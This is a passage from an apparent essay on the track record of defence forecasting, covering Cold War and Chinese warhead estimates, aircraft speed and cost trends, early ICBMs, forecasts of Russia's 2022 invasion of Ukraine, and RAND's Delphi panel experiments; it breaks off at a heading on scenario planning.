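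Many American officials and strategists feared a "window of vulnerability" in the early and mid-1980s, when a Soviet first strike could destroy nearly all of America's land-based missiles before new ones entered service. In 1978 the intelligence agencies projected that by 1988 only about 17 of the 1,000 American missiles in silos would survive an attack with two warheads aimed at each. Their estimates had become more pessimistic partly because of Team B, a panel set up in 1976 to challenge them.

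Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, checked the estimates against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a former senior adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee. Podvig calculates that the Soviet missile force's ability to destroy American silos in 1991 barely matched what the agencies had credited it with a decade earlier, mainly because its missiles were less accurate than the agencies had thought. The agencies also thought Soviet silos could withstand 5,000 pounds per square inch or more, but the strongest could withstand only 1,500, and about 40% could withstand no more than 150.

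The warhead forecasts missed a plateau, as trend extrapolation can. In 1977 the agencies wrote that Soviet military programmes had grown at a more or less steady pace for two decades, and expected this to continue. In 1981–82 they forecast about 10,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by 1988. Soviet plans from around 1970 had set a target of 6,200–6,500 by the early 1980s, to be held for the rest of the decade. Multiplying the missiles that Podvig lists for 1988 by the warheads each type carried gives about 6,500. Soviet planners had chosen the plateau more than ten years before, and nothing in the earlier trend would have shown an outsider where it was.

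The agencies could defend their forecast of 10,000 by pointing out that it assumed the Soviet Union would break the limits in the SALT II arms treaty. Their forecasts from 1975 to 1979 ranged from 6,500 to 9,000, and the low end was about right. The later forecast of 10,000 was less accurate, even though the analysts had several more years of evidence.

### Whether overestimates drove the arms race

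Critics of American policy argued in the 1960s and 1970s that overestimates of Soviet forces sped up the arms race, because American planners expected too many Soviet weapons and bought enough to meet an even worse case, the Soviet Union responded, and the cycle repeated. Wohlstetter's *Rivals, but No "Race"* disputed both the claim that planners routinely overestimated and the reasoning that linked overestimates to higher spending. A government that expects a very large threat may decide that a response is hopeless. McNamara gave the growth of Soviet missile forces as his reason for not building a full missile defence for American cities. A low estimate can also encourage spending. In the 1950s the United States built expensive defences against bombers, partly because influential studies assumed that it would not face ICBMs until the late 1960s. Wohlstetter added that American spending on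 strategic forces had fallen steeply since a high plateau in 1956–61.

These examples show that an overestimate need not lead to more weapons. The fall in spending is weak evidence for this, because it came mostly in years when officials were underestimating Soviet forces. The plateau in spending before that fall included the years of the missile gap. Bird and Bird report that the Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Podvig regards the American build-up of the late 1970s and early 1980s as largely a reaction to the Soviet programme and to the fear of a window of vulnerability. The build-up included a new land-based missile, a new submarine missile and the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for missile defences.

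Overestimates probably helped to raise American spending in both periods, though nobody can say how much the United States would have bought with better information. The critics' other claim, that American spending drove the Soviet Union to build more, has less support. Podvig finds that internal pressures, mainly the momentum of the Soviet arms industry, drove the Soviet build-up of the 1970s. Overestimates can therefore waste a great deal of money without setting off an arms race.

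### China's warheads

The US Defense Department now makes similar forecasts about China in an annual report to Congress. In 2020 it estimated China's stockpile in the low 200s and expected it to double over the next decade, according to a passage from its latest report quoted in Schneider (2026), *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*. In 2021 the department raised the forecast sharply. That year independent researchers revealed three new missile fields with room for up to 320 launchers, according to Korda (2026), *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*. By May 2023, according to the department's figures, China had more than twice as many warheads as in 2020, seven years ahead of the 2020 forecast.

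| Year of report | Warheads China had, by the department's estimate | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | low 200s | about double |
| 2023 | more than 500 in May 2023 | more than 1,000 |
| 2024 | more than 600 in mid-2024 | more than 1,000 |
| 2025 | low 600s through 2024 | more than 1,000 |

The 2023 figures come from the South China Morning Post's *China sees Russia partnership as crucial to its great-power ambitions*, and the 2024 estimate comes from Kuramitsu's *Pentagon Says Chinese Nuclear Arsenal Still Growing* (2025).

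The department had estimated that China was adding about 100 warheads a year, but in December 2025 it reported slower production (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Schneider doubts that a slowdown fits with the "massive nuclear expansion" described in the same report. In July 2026, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) independently put the stockpile at about 600, with more warheads in production. If that is right, China would have to add roughly 90 a year to reach 1,000 by the end of 2030, which is close to the old pace. In 2022 the department forecast about 1,500 warheads by 2035 if China kept up its pace, but it has not repeated that figure.

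It is too early to check the forecast for 2030, and the 2020 forecast has only been checked against other estimates. Satellite images can show how many silos there are, but not how many contain missiles or how many warheads each missile carries. The department believes that China has loaded more than 100 of the new silos. As of January 2026, Korda, who monitors the sites at the Federation of American Scientists, had not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images to confirm this. Korda also says that China cannot currently produce plutonium in large quantities and would probably need more to keep expanding its arsenal. Two new reactors could supply it, and recent images suggest that the first may be running.

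Whether China speeds up again also depends on what its leaders think they need. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues from Chinese sources that since the 1960s the size and form of the force have followed the leaders' view of who their main adversary is. Many people in Washington instead see the build-up as a rush to match the United States. Both explanations are consistent with the rise from the low 200s to about 600 warheads, but they imply different levels at which it might stop.

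## Case histories: aircraft speed, the first ballistic missiles and Ukraine in 2022

Comparing forecasts with later counts shows how large the errors were. Historians study individual cases to find out why forecasters make them. In three well-documented cases, forecasts failed in different ways: aircraft speeds stopped rising, the intercontinental missile arrived about ten years earlier than forecast, and the Russian army did far worse in Ukraine than analysts had expected from its equipment and budget.

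### Aircraft speed

Aviation forecasters in the 1950s had good reason to track top speed. It was easy to measure, air forces wanted more of it, and it had been rising for half a century, most steeply at the end. According to Invention & Technology's *The Closing of the Aviation Frontier*, test pilots first passed Mach 2, twice the speed of sound, in 1953. In September 1956 one reached Mach 3.2, nearly 2,100 miles per hour, and died when his plane went out of control. Over the same three years the newest fighters went from just above Mach 1 to above Mach 2. Extending that pace of one Mach every three years would have given Mach 11 by 1980.

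Professional forecasters were more careful. *New Directions for Forecasting Air Travel Passenger Demand* (Garvett and Taneja, 1974) describes two methods that Ralph Lenz, who worked on forecasting for the US Air Force, applied in the 1960s. One used the speed of current fighters as an indicator of the speed of future airliners, because Lenz had found that transport aircraft reached a given speed six years after combat aircraft in the 1920s and eleven years after them in the 1950s.

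For the other method, Lenz used a logistic curve. He set its ceiling at 17,400 mph, the speed of a satellite 100 miles up. His formula was

speed = 17,400 ÷ (1 + 140e^(−0.652x)),

where x is the number of decades since 1920. It gives about 1,540 mph for 1960, very close to the record of 1,526 mph that an American F-106 fighter had set in December 1959. It also gives about 4,600 mph for 1980 and 9,900 mph for 2000.

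Robert Ayres, a physicist at the Hudson Institute, plotted a separate speed curve for each means of transport, from trains and cars to jets and rockets, and drew one "envelope" curve touching them all. Like Kott's line for computing speed, the envelope joined many S-curves. The chart showed nuclear rockets as the next step.

Engineers in the 1960s also expected aircraft speeds to keep rising. *A Study of Hypersonic Aircraft* (Wall, 1964) plotted the steep rise in the speed of NASA's research aircraft and suggested that military aircraft might follow, and then airliners. Wall's group at NASA was looking 10 to 20 years ahead and studying a hydrogen-fuelled aircraft that would carry 200 to 400 passengers at Mach 6 to 8, though Wall called the ranges on his charts only "probable goals". A blog post, *We were supposed to go this fast* (2011), describes a bolder projection from 1968 by the aerospace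 company LTV, which expected airliners to cruise at Mach 3 to 4 and fighters and bombers at Mach 5 to 8 by the late 1980s.

Instead, military aircraft levelled off at around Mach 2.5, or about 1,650 mph, and airliners stayed below the speed of sound, apart from a few supersonic types such as Concorde. The predictions from Lenz's formula were therefore nearly three times too high for 1980 and six times too high for 2000. A few special aircraft went faster. The SR-71 spy plane flew routinely at Mach 3.2, and the rocket-powered X-15 reached Mach 6.7 in October 1967 (Hallion, 2010, *Hypersonic Power Projection*), but neither led to a general class of faster aircraft.

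Heat made each further step harder. When an aircraft flies fast, the air it brings to a stop at its nose heats up to roughly

T = T₀ × (1 + 0.2M²),

where M is the Mach number and T₀ is the temperature of the surrounding air, measured from absolute zero. High in the atmosphere T₀ is about 217 kelvin, or −56°C. The formula gives about 117°C at Mach 2, 215°C at Mach 2.5 and 390°C at Mach 3.2. Ordinary aluminium alloys lose much of their strength well before 215°C, so the builders of the SR-71 used titanium. It wore out drill bits after seventeen holes, and panels that workers had welded in summer fell apart because the city put more chlorine in the washing water then.

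Engineers were still overcoming such problems when governments stopped paying for more speed. In 1956 two American researchers worked out how an aircraft could ride on its own shock wave, which allowed the Air Force to order the B-70, a bomber that would fly its whole mission at Mach 3. But the missile programmes were growing and the Air Force's budget was not keeping up. In 1959 the White House cut the planned fleet of 62 bombers to a prototype. The next year a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which flew at 70,000 feet, the altitude planned for the B-70. Robert McNamara then refused to buy a fighter version of the SR-71, because he thought slower and cheaper interceptors could handle the Soviet threat, and had the SR-71's tooling scrapped.

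The American supersonic airliner programme ended in March 1971, when the House of Representatives voted against it by 215 to 204. Opponents objected to the subsidy, the noise and the pollution. One airline chairman said a single midnight flight across the country would wake ten million people.

Lenz used a curve with a ceiling, the usual remedy for naive extrapolation. A plain exponential with the same early growth gives about 6,200 mph for 1980, so the ceiling lowered the forecast by only a quarter. He based the ceiling on orbital mechanics, but the limit that applied depended on what governments would pay for, which the speed data did not show. Someone following the missile budget might have anticipated that limit from August 1957, when the Air Force cancelled a major fighter project and a pilotless Mach 3 bomber.

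Ayres's envelope held up for longer, since Apollo crews came back from the Moon at about 25,000 mph, but it didn't help anyone decide which fighters to order. Designers kept improving fighters in other ways, with better electronics, agility and stealth. One remedy is to measure how far the best aircraft have advanced on several qualities combined. Inman, Anderson and Harmon tested a technique for doing this in *U.S. Fighter Jet Introductions from 1944 to 1982*. They used fighters from 1944 to 1960 to predict when the fighters of 1960 to 1982 would first fly, and got closer than an ordinary regression did. But they had helped to develop the technique, and they already knew the actual dates.

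### The price of one aircraft

While speed levelled off, the price of an aircraft kept rising. Norman Augustine, an aerospace executive and former Army official, observed in the 1980s that the cost of a tactical aircraft had quadrupled every ten years since the Wright brothers. The defence budget grew much more slowly. He extended both trends and concluded that the entire American defence budget would buy only one aircraft in 2054.

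In the mid-1980s, a fighter cost roughly $25 million and the defence budget was roughly $250 billion, enough to buy 10,000 aircraft. If the budget stayed flat and the price quadrupled every decade, the budget would buy only one aircraft after about 66 years, or around 2050. Augustine meant the projection as a joke with a warning in it, since nobody would keep buying aircraft at those prices.

Fighter prices rose far more slowly than his trend line implied. If they had quadrupled every decade, the successor to a $25 million fighter of 1984 would have cost more than $4 billion by 2021. That year the Air Force was paying about $80 million for an F-35A.

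The extrapolation also used the wrong measure. Air forces buy aircraft partly to destroy targets, and guided weapons and better electronics let each aircraft destroy many more of them. Invention & Technology repeats an estimate that six F-16s could do the work of a hundred Flying Fortress bombers from the Second World War. So the cost of an aircraft rose steeply, while the cost of destroying a target may well have fallen. As aircraft get more expensive each year, buyers have a stronger reason to find another way to do the job, as they did when missiles took over from the B-70, but a trend like Augustine's does not show which alternative they will choose.

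### The first intercontinental missiles

The German V-2, the best long-range rocket of 1945, carried about a tonne of explosive some 200 miles and often missed by several miles. The atomic bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki weighed more than four tonnes, and a rocket would have had to carry it thousands of miles to reach the Soviet Union from America.

By December 1945, people were writing about a 3,000-mile rocket that could drop an atomic bomb on a chosen city. That month Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, told a Senate committee that nobody in the world knew how to build such a rocket and that it would remain impossible for many years. "I think we can leave that out of our thinking," he said.

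Less than two weeks later, von Karman delivered *Toward New Horizons*, which forecast pilotless weapons of that range. According to Hallion, the group at Douglas Aircraft that became RAND told the Army Air Forces in May 1946 that engineers could already design a craft fast enough to orbit the Earth. A rocket that can put such a craft into orbit can also send a warhead to another continent.

Bush's view lasted longer among the people who planned America's defences. The air defence studies that had assumed there would be no ICBMs before the late 1960s were wrong by about a decade. The Soviet Union tested its first ICBM in 1957, and the United States put its first on alert in autumn 1959.

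The planners had misjudged the hydrogen bomb. Besides allowing bigger bombs, fusion made bombs of medium and low yield smaller, lighter and cheaper, and so much easier to put on a rocket. But both supporters and opponents of the hydrogen bomb in Washington saw it mainly as a bigger bomb. Wohlstetter recalls that the first debates inside the government were about weapons of 25 or 40 megatons (a megaton equals a million tons of TNT).

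It also made accuracy less important. The distance at which a blast destroys buildings grows with the cube root of the bomb's energy. A one-megaton warhead has nearly 70 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, so it would flatten ordinary houses about four times as far away, out to nearly four nautical miles instead of about one. If a missile typically misses by three nautical miles, the smaller bomb will usually explode too far away to destroy its target, but the larger one will usually still wreck a city.

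Early in 1954 a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann worked through this reasoning for the Air Force. It recommended relaxing the requirement that half the missiles land within 1,500 feet of the target to two or three nautical miles. It thought a crash programme could produce an ICBM in about six to eight years, which proved slightly pessimistic. Its members asked how light a warhead would soon be and how good a rocket it would need, rather than extrapolating from past rocket ranges, on which they had no more data than Bush.

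By then planners no longer dismissed the missile, but they underrated its accuracy. In the mid-1950s they expected half of America's ICBMs to miss their targets by more than three to five nautical miles, landing outside a circle of 28 to 80 square miles. At the end of the decade they still assumed the larger circle for Soviet missiles, while greatly overestimating how many there would be. Even the first missiles on both sides were more accurate than that. By 1974, Wohlstetter wrote, the circle had long measured tenths of a square mile, and he expected it to shrink to hundredths and eventually to thousandths. The American Peacekeeper missile, which entered service in 1986, had a typical error of about 100 metres, which gives a circle of about a hundredth of a square mile.

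The low expectations of the 1950s mattered because strategists built a doctrine on them. A month after Sputnik, the Naval Warfare Analysis Group, a team of researchers then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that cities were possibly the only practical target for long-range missiles. Attacking cities would take at most 1,000 megatons, whereas attacking the enemy's weapons would take at least 10,000. The idea that a modest number of missiles is enough rested partly on a technical weakness that was already disappearing, though the researchers also had other grounds for it, chiefly the fear of an arms race. The idea later led American officials to expect a small Soviet force. Wohlstetter, who opposed the doctrine, complained that many people still held to it in 1974.

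May (2001) argues in *Science Forecasting*, a paper in a British defence journal, that extrapolation cannot predict the effect of a major scientific breakthrough, but that a forecaster can study what turns a breakthrough into a usable technology. The history of the ICBM supports both points. Extrapolating rocket range before 1952 would not have predicted the hydrogen bomb. American scientists tested one in November of that year, and von Neumann's committee recognised what it meant for rockets only a little over a year later.

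### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

In 2008 the Russian army beat Georgia in five days but performed poorly, and the government set out to modernise it. Western analysts tracked the reforms by what they could count. Russia planned to spend about 20 trillion roubles on weapons by 2020 and to raise the share of modern equipment in its forces to 70%, a target its defence ministry said it had met. In 2021 Russia spent about eleven times as much on defence as Ukraine, and had more than four times as many people on active service and about three times as many tanks.

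By mid-February 2022 American officials estimated that Russia had massed between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and around Ukraine. They correctly forecast an invasion, but they also expected it to succeed quickly. According to press reports, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told members of Congress in early February that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Many independent analysts expected Ukraine's regular army to collapse within days or weeks, and some argued that Western weapons would make little difference. The Russian government also expected a quick victory. Its plan allowed ten days for the main operation, according to later research by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank.

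Russia invaded on 24 February. The RUSI researchers estimated that its troops outnumbered the defenders north of Kyiv by about twelve to one. The Russians failed to take the city and had withdrawn from the whole region by early April. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, head of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators in March that he had doubted Ukraine's will to fight, and called this "a bad assessment on my part".

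In 2024 Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien reviewed the forecasts for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, in a report subtitled *A Study in Analytic Failure*. They argued that analysts had given too much weight to Russian equipment, doctrine and reforms, and too little to factors that are harder to count, such as leadership, corruption, training and morale. Analysts made the opposite mistake about Ukraine, which they tended to describe as corrupt and divided. Cohen and O'Brien also blamed the make-up of the field, which was small and had far more specialists in Russia than in Ukraine, and its members' reliance on one another's work.

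Specialists on the Russian armed forces offer a different explanation. In 2023 Dara Massicot, then at RAND, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the invasion plan broke Russia's own military principles. The Kremlin kept it secret from most of the troops involved, spread them over several fronts and assumed that few Ukrainians would resist. On this view the analysts had judged the army roughly correctly but had expected it to fight as it had trained. Michael Kofman and Rob Lee wrote in 2022 that Russia had built its army for a short war and left many units short of infantry, expecting to call up more men for a large war, but the Kremlin then started a large war without calling them up.

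The next months only partly settle the argument. From April 2022 Russia concentrated on the Donbas region in eastern Ukraine and relied on massed artillery, much as its doctrine prescribed. It still took about two months to capture two mid-sized cities, Sievierodonetsk and Lysychansk, which suggests that the plan was not the only problem. But Russia had already lost many of its best troops, and Ukraine had mobilised and was receiving Western weapons, so the Donbas campaign is a poor guide to what a better plan would have achieved in February.

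Both explanations leave out the relative size of the two forces. The invading force was about the size of Ukraine's regular army, and Ukraine could call up hundreds of thousands more people. An old rule of thumb is that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength at the point of attack. Analysts who expected a quick Russian win were therefore relying on the quality of the Russian army as well as its size, and their evidence for its quality was largely spending and the share of modern equipment. Nobody had been able to check these proxies for fighting power against a war with a large, determined opponent, because Russia had not fought one since the reforms.

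The war then changed which weapons were worth counting. By early 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI estimated that small drones accounted for 60–70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. A drone costing a few hundred dollars could disable a tank worth millions, so a lead in tanks mattered less than it had in 2022. At sea, Ukraine had almost no warships left, yet by early 2024 it had sunk or damaged about a third of Russia's Black Sea Fleet with missiles and uncrewed boats.

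Ukrainian officials said the country made about two million drones in 2024, but Watling and Reynolds found that 60–80% of its small attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the skill of the operators. Both sides kept changing their jamming equipment and the ways around it, so a count of drones could go out of date as a measure of strength within months.

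### Which forecasts people remember

Stories like these are easy to find, but they are a poor guide to how often defence forecasting fails, because historians write more about failures than successes. Suppose planners make 1,000 forecasts and 100 turn out badly. If historians write up 30 of the failures and three of the successes, a reader might conclude that about 90% of forecasts fail, when the true figure is 10%.

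Each of these cases includes a correct forecast that few people remember. Von Karman was right about long-range missiles in the same month that Bush was wrong. Wohlstetter's extrapolation of missile accuracy held up well. American intelligence agencies forecast the invasion of Ukraine when many European governments, and many Ukrainians, doubted it would happen.

Hindsight also distorts the cases that do get written up. *We Can See Clearly Now* (Conetta, 2006) examines the best-known case, France's failure to prepare for the German tank attack of May 1940. Conetta points out that France spent a larger share of its national product on defence between the wars than any other power, created its first mechanised division in 1935, and had more tanks than Germany used in the west. Its generals had tried to learn from the last war, in which attacks on defended lines had killed millions. These facts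 complicate the usual story that German officers saw the future of war while French generals refused to look ahead.

The outcome was not obvious to the Germans either. Most of their general staff did not fully grasp what their tanks could do in France, even during the attack. The Germans dropped their original, more cautious plan partly because the Belgians had obtained a copy. In Conetta's view, Germany's advantage came more from a willingness to take risks than from better foresight. The same methods failed in Russia, where the distances were greater and the defenders learned to absorb the attacks. If the German gamble had also failed in 1940, historians might now cite the French army as an example of sensible planning.

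Counting equipment would have misled an analyst in 1940, much as it did in 2022. France had 4,360 modern military aircraft worldwide, more than Germany had sent to the west. But France, Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands together flew 1,610 combat aircraft in the battle, against 3,270 German ones. Many French aircraft sat in crates or at distant airfields, because the air force had spent years arguing with the army and the government over whether its main job was to bomb cities or support troops.

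A single case also rarely shows which cause mattered most. Heat, cost and missiles all worked against faster aircraft in the same decade, and there is no way to observe what would have happened without one of them. The evidence from 1956 to 1971 is consistent with blaming the missiles, which suggests that forecasters should watch for rival technologies, or the heat, which suggests that they should study the physics.

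Forecasters who look to past wars for lessons have the same difficulty at the time. *Tomorrow's Army* (Echevarria, 1998) shows that before 1914 many professional officers understood how deadly modern rifles and artillery had become, and that some foresaw a stalemate. They still thought that enough firepower at the right place would let an attacker through. The latest large war, the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, seemed to support this view, because the Japanese had made many successful attacks on Russian positions with the support of heavy artillery and machine guns.

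## Experiments on Delphi panels

Expert panels are easier to test than most forecasting methods because researchers can put the same questions to several groups of people, treat the groups differently and compare their answers. Historical cases such as the battle of France can't be rerun with better forecasters. RAND's staff ran such experiments on Delphi panels in the late 1960s. By then, companies and government agencies were copying the method from a study that RAND had published in 1964.

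### The 1964 study

For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), Gordon and Helmer asked about 150 people for forecasts reaching up to 50 years ahead. Of the 82 who replied, 42 were RAND employees or consultants. The others included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Gordon and Helmer sorted them into six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war and future weapons, and sent each panel four questionnaires about two months apart.

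Gordon and Helmer began by asking the science panel to name inventions that the world urgently needed and could achieve within 50 years, and reduced the replies to 49 items. In the next round, each member divided the probability of each item among future periods, and Gordon and Helmer calculated the year by which that person gave the item an even chance. They then reported the group's view of the less settled items and asked members who differed to explain why.

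In Gordon and Helmer's study, panel members estimated when the use of drugs to change people's personalities would become widespread and accepted. The median date was 2050 in the second round, 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth. The median moved earlier in the fourth round even though members had just read a minority's argument that the change would take 50 years or more. The minority argued that research had barely begun and the public would resist. The middle half of the answers also narrowed in that round, from 1980–2033 to 1980–2000. Gordon and Helmer reworded the question between rounds, so it is unclear how much of the shift came from the arguments.

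For repeated questions, the middle half of the answers typically spanned five-eighths as many years by the end as it had at first. Some of that narrowing may reflect changes in who replied, since 36% to 53% of each panel's participants answered only one of its questionnaires.

Gordon later listed the forecasts that looked right, among them organ transplants, machine translation, better weather forecasts and oral contraceptives. Oral contraceptives were barely a forecast, because American women had been taking the pill since 1960. The panels also expected controlled nuclear fusion to supply power by 1986, regional weather control by 1990 and general immunisation against bacteria and viruses by 1994. The automation panel thought that by 1990 a machine would understand standard IQ tests and score above 150.

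The panels' forecasts were too confident as well as too early. Three panels also gave the year by which they were 90% sure each event would happen, typically 1.8 times as far away as the year by which they gave it an even chance. At that ratio, a panel that gave fusion power an even chance by 1986 would have been 90% sure of it by about 2004.

The panels also considered using telepathy for communication, recruiting enemy populations by mass hypnosis and breeding intelligent apes and dolphins for menial work. The median forecast for the working animals was 2020. One respondent's comment on the military value of mind reading was that "most minds aren't worth reading". Gordon and Helmer wrote that they were surprised the panel had not rejected the control of gravity outright.

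The population panel's forecast was more ordinary, but badly wrong. The panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000 and 8 billion by 2100. There were about 6.1 billion in 2000, and the world passed 8 billion in 2022. Bauman's (2020) RAND retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, had put the error in the 8 billion date at about 80 years.

### Questions with answers that researchers could check

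In *The Delphi Method*, Norman Dalkey (1969) reports experiments he and his RAND colleagues ran in 1968 to test whether the procedure made answers more accurate. They paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate figures the students did not know but the researchers could look up, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. The students gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions. Their first guesses at the same figure often differed by a factor of 10,000.

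A group's median is a sensible choice when answers vary this much, because it is always at least as close to the true figure as half of the members' answers are. Dalkey's team wanted to know whether anonymous feedback could improve on that. In one experiment, two groups of five each answered 20 questions, half by discussion and half by anonymous questionnaire. The questionnaire answers were closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion answers on seven. Chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable to the questionnaires about one time in eight.

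In another experiment, 23 students answered 20 questions alone, saw the group's median and the range of the middle half of its answers, and answered again. The median improved on eight questions and got worse on four. The students then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and answered a third time. The median improved on nine questions and got worse on eight, so discussion barely improved accuracy overall.

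Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, repeated the feedback test with real forecasts. In May 1969 they asked 151 students to predict economic, political and population figures that would become known within about six months. They could later check 32 of the 40 questions, and because each question went to four groups, this gave 128 results.

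| What the group did between estimates | Median improved | Stayed the same | Got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw anonymous feedback, almanac questions (Dalkey) | 89 | 80 | 51 |
| Saw anonymous feedback, short-range forecasts (Dalkey and Brown) | 45 | 69 | 14 |
| Talked face to face, almanac questions (Dalkey) | 9 | 3 | 8 |

So feedback helped more often than it hurt, but only slightly. Dalkey and Brown measured a group's error as

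error = |ln(group median ÷ true answer)|,

which is 0 for a perfect answer and 1 for an answer that is wrong by a factor of 2.7. The average error of the groups that gave single estimates fell from 1.00 to 0.96, so a typical group went from being wrong by a factor of 2.7 to being wrong by a factor of 2.6.

After feedback, the spread of answers shrank far more than the error did. Dalkey and Brown divided each question's error by its spread, and this ratio typically rose by a factor of 1.8. Since the error had barely changed, the spread must have narrowed by nearly half. They called this overconvergence. A reader who saw only the second-round answers would think the group knew much more than it did. The first-round spread was a better guide to accuracy, because the questions on which students first disagreed most also tended to have the largest errors.

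Dalkey attributes the modest gain in accuracy to the members who changed their answers, because those who kept theirs tended to be more accurate from the start. Suppose the true figure is 100. Five members are fairly sure of themselves and guess 120 on average, while five others guess 200, so the group's average is 160. After hearing this average, the sure members keep their answers and the others move to 160, which lowers the group's average to 140. The answer improves because the less informed members moved, even though nobody learned anything new about the subject.

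Dalkey also found that the students moved towards the median much more strongly than towards the true answer. In a separate test, his team asked members with unusual answers for their reasons and passed these on to the group. This did not make the answers more accurate.

These results come from students guessing at facts or forecasting a few months ahead. They show how anonymous feedback changes a group's estimates, but are weak evidence about specialists forecasting weapons 20 years ahead.

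### Sackman's attack and the replies

In 1974 RAND published a long critique of the Delphi method, which it had invented. In *Delphi Assessment*, Harold Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies and related works for the Air Force and judged the method by the standards psychologists apply to questionnaires and experiments. He concluded that it was unreliable and "scientifically unvalidated", and advised governments and companies to stop using it until somebody had tested it properly.

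Sackman argued that agreement at the end of a Delphi exercise is no evidence of truth, because the procedure pushes people towards the majority view. He called the result "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He also complained that organisers chose experts unsystematically, that these experts often did no better than laypeople, and that vague questions invited snap judgements. Few organisers checked the forecasts against events. He admitted that he had not read all the applied studies and had not proved that most were wrong.

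Dalkey's experiments support him on agreement. The long-range record does too, since most of the 1964 forecasts in Mullins's sample never came true.

The best reply to Sackman is Gordon and Helmer's argument, made ten years earlier, that officials will ask experts about the distant future in any case, and that ordinary committees suffer at least as much from vague questions, doubtful expertise and social pressure. Sackman did not compare Delphi with other forecasting methods, so he did not answer this argument.

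In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, Rowe and Wright (1999) collected the studies that made such comparisons. Delphi groups did better than simple averages of judgements from people who had not interacted in 12 studies, worse in two and about the same in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and about the same in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured group methods. These tallies don't show how large the differences were, and the gain in Dalkey and Brown's experiment was only about 4%. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the review, notes that few validation studies exist and that many leave out the relevant conditions.

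Other defenders of Delphi stopped claiming accuracy as its advantage. In *Futures research* (1989), Gordon called most of his early ideas about the field naive in retrospect. He later wrote that a Delphi panel is probably no more accurate than any other expert, but he valued it as a way to collect reasons, including reasons for disagreement. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, proposes judging forecasts by how well they separate genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty. Delphi does badly by that standard if its organisers publish only the last round, because feedback removes much of the disagreement but not the error.

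### Why panels tend to keep the trend

Averaging removes the mistakes that people make separately but leaves the ones they share. If each of n experts has an individual error of typical size s, and all of them share an error b, the typical error of their average is

√(b² + s²/n).

If 16 experts' dates for a weapon scatter by about ten years and the experts share no error, their average will typically be off by 2.5 years. If they all assume that funding will continue and this puts every date ten years too early, their average will be off by about 10.3 years, and adding another hundred experts will barely help. Dalkey's groups made larger errors than their scatter alone would produce, which suggests that even students guessing at almanac figures shared some bias. Specialists have more in common than students, because they have watched the same trend and often work on the programmes that sustain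 it.

The 1964 space panel, for example, agreed closely about the next 15 years, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the firm timetable the specialists expected to keep. The panels' forecasts for 1984 included a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flights past Mars and Venus. But Congress cut NASA's budget, the last Apollo crew left the Moon in December 1972, and none of this happened. The specialists' agreement reflected a shared plan and was weak evidence that governments would keep paying for it.

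Feedback can make the problem worse. In the worked example above, the group improved because its most confident members were also its best informed. Suppose instead that those five members are extending a familiar trend, and that a break is about to push the true figure to 250. The same shift in the average, from 160 to 140, now takes the group further from the truth, because the people who expected something unusual have deferred to those who were sure of the trend.

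Gordon concedes that organisers also demand more work from members with extreme opinions, and that those who do not hold them strongly may switch sides to avoid writing out their reasons. Gordon and Helmer accepted that their own study had leaned too far against the "far-out predictor" and that they should have pressed minorities for more reasons. They also said that such a study could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs and could only narrow down events "which can be extrapolated from the present".

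Panels do sometimes forecast a break in a trend. The population panel expected growth to slow much sooner than a plain extension of past growth implied, mainly because birth control would spread. Growth did slow, but less quickly than the panel expected, and its forecast for 2000 was a billion people too low. Extending growth at 2% a year, roughly the rate at the time, would have given about 6.4 billion, which was 0.3 billion too high.

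A median forecast can also hide a break that every panellist thinks possible. Suppose 15 experts all see a 20% chance that a new engine will double a missile's range by 2012, and an 80% chance that the old trend will continue. If asked for the most likely range, all 15 will give the trend figure. The median will match the trend and the spread will be zero, even though every expert sees a 20% chance of a break. The same can happen in surveys of AI experts that ask for a single date or figure.

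Gordon and Helmer partly avoided this with their weapons panel by asking about the driver directly. For each weapon, members gave one date assuming government policy stayed the same and another assuming a crash programme. For more than half of the weapons, they thought a crash programme would at least halve the wait. When they then had to give a single date that allowed for the chance of such a programme, their answers became about 30% less precise. They did not know whether the government would make a decision that could move the dates by years.

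## Tests of scenario planning and red teams

Gordon and Helmer used two small scenarios when they asked for dates with and without a crash programme. Scenario planning extends this to several drivers at once. Its advocates claim that working through several futures helps people both predict and prepare better. Researchers have tested both claims, though not often. A method could easily improve preparation while making predictions worse.

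### Scenarios and prediction

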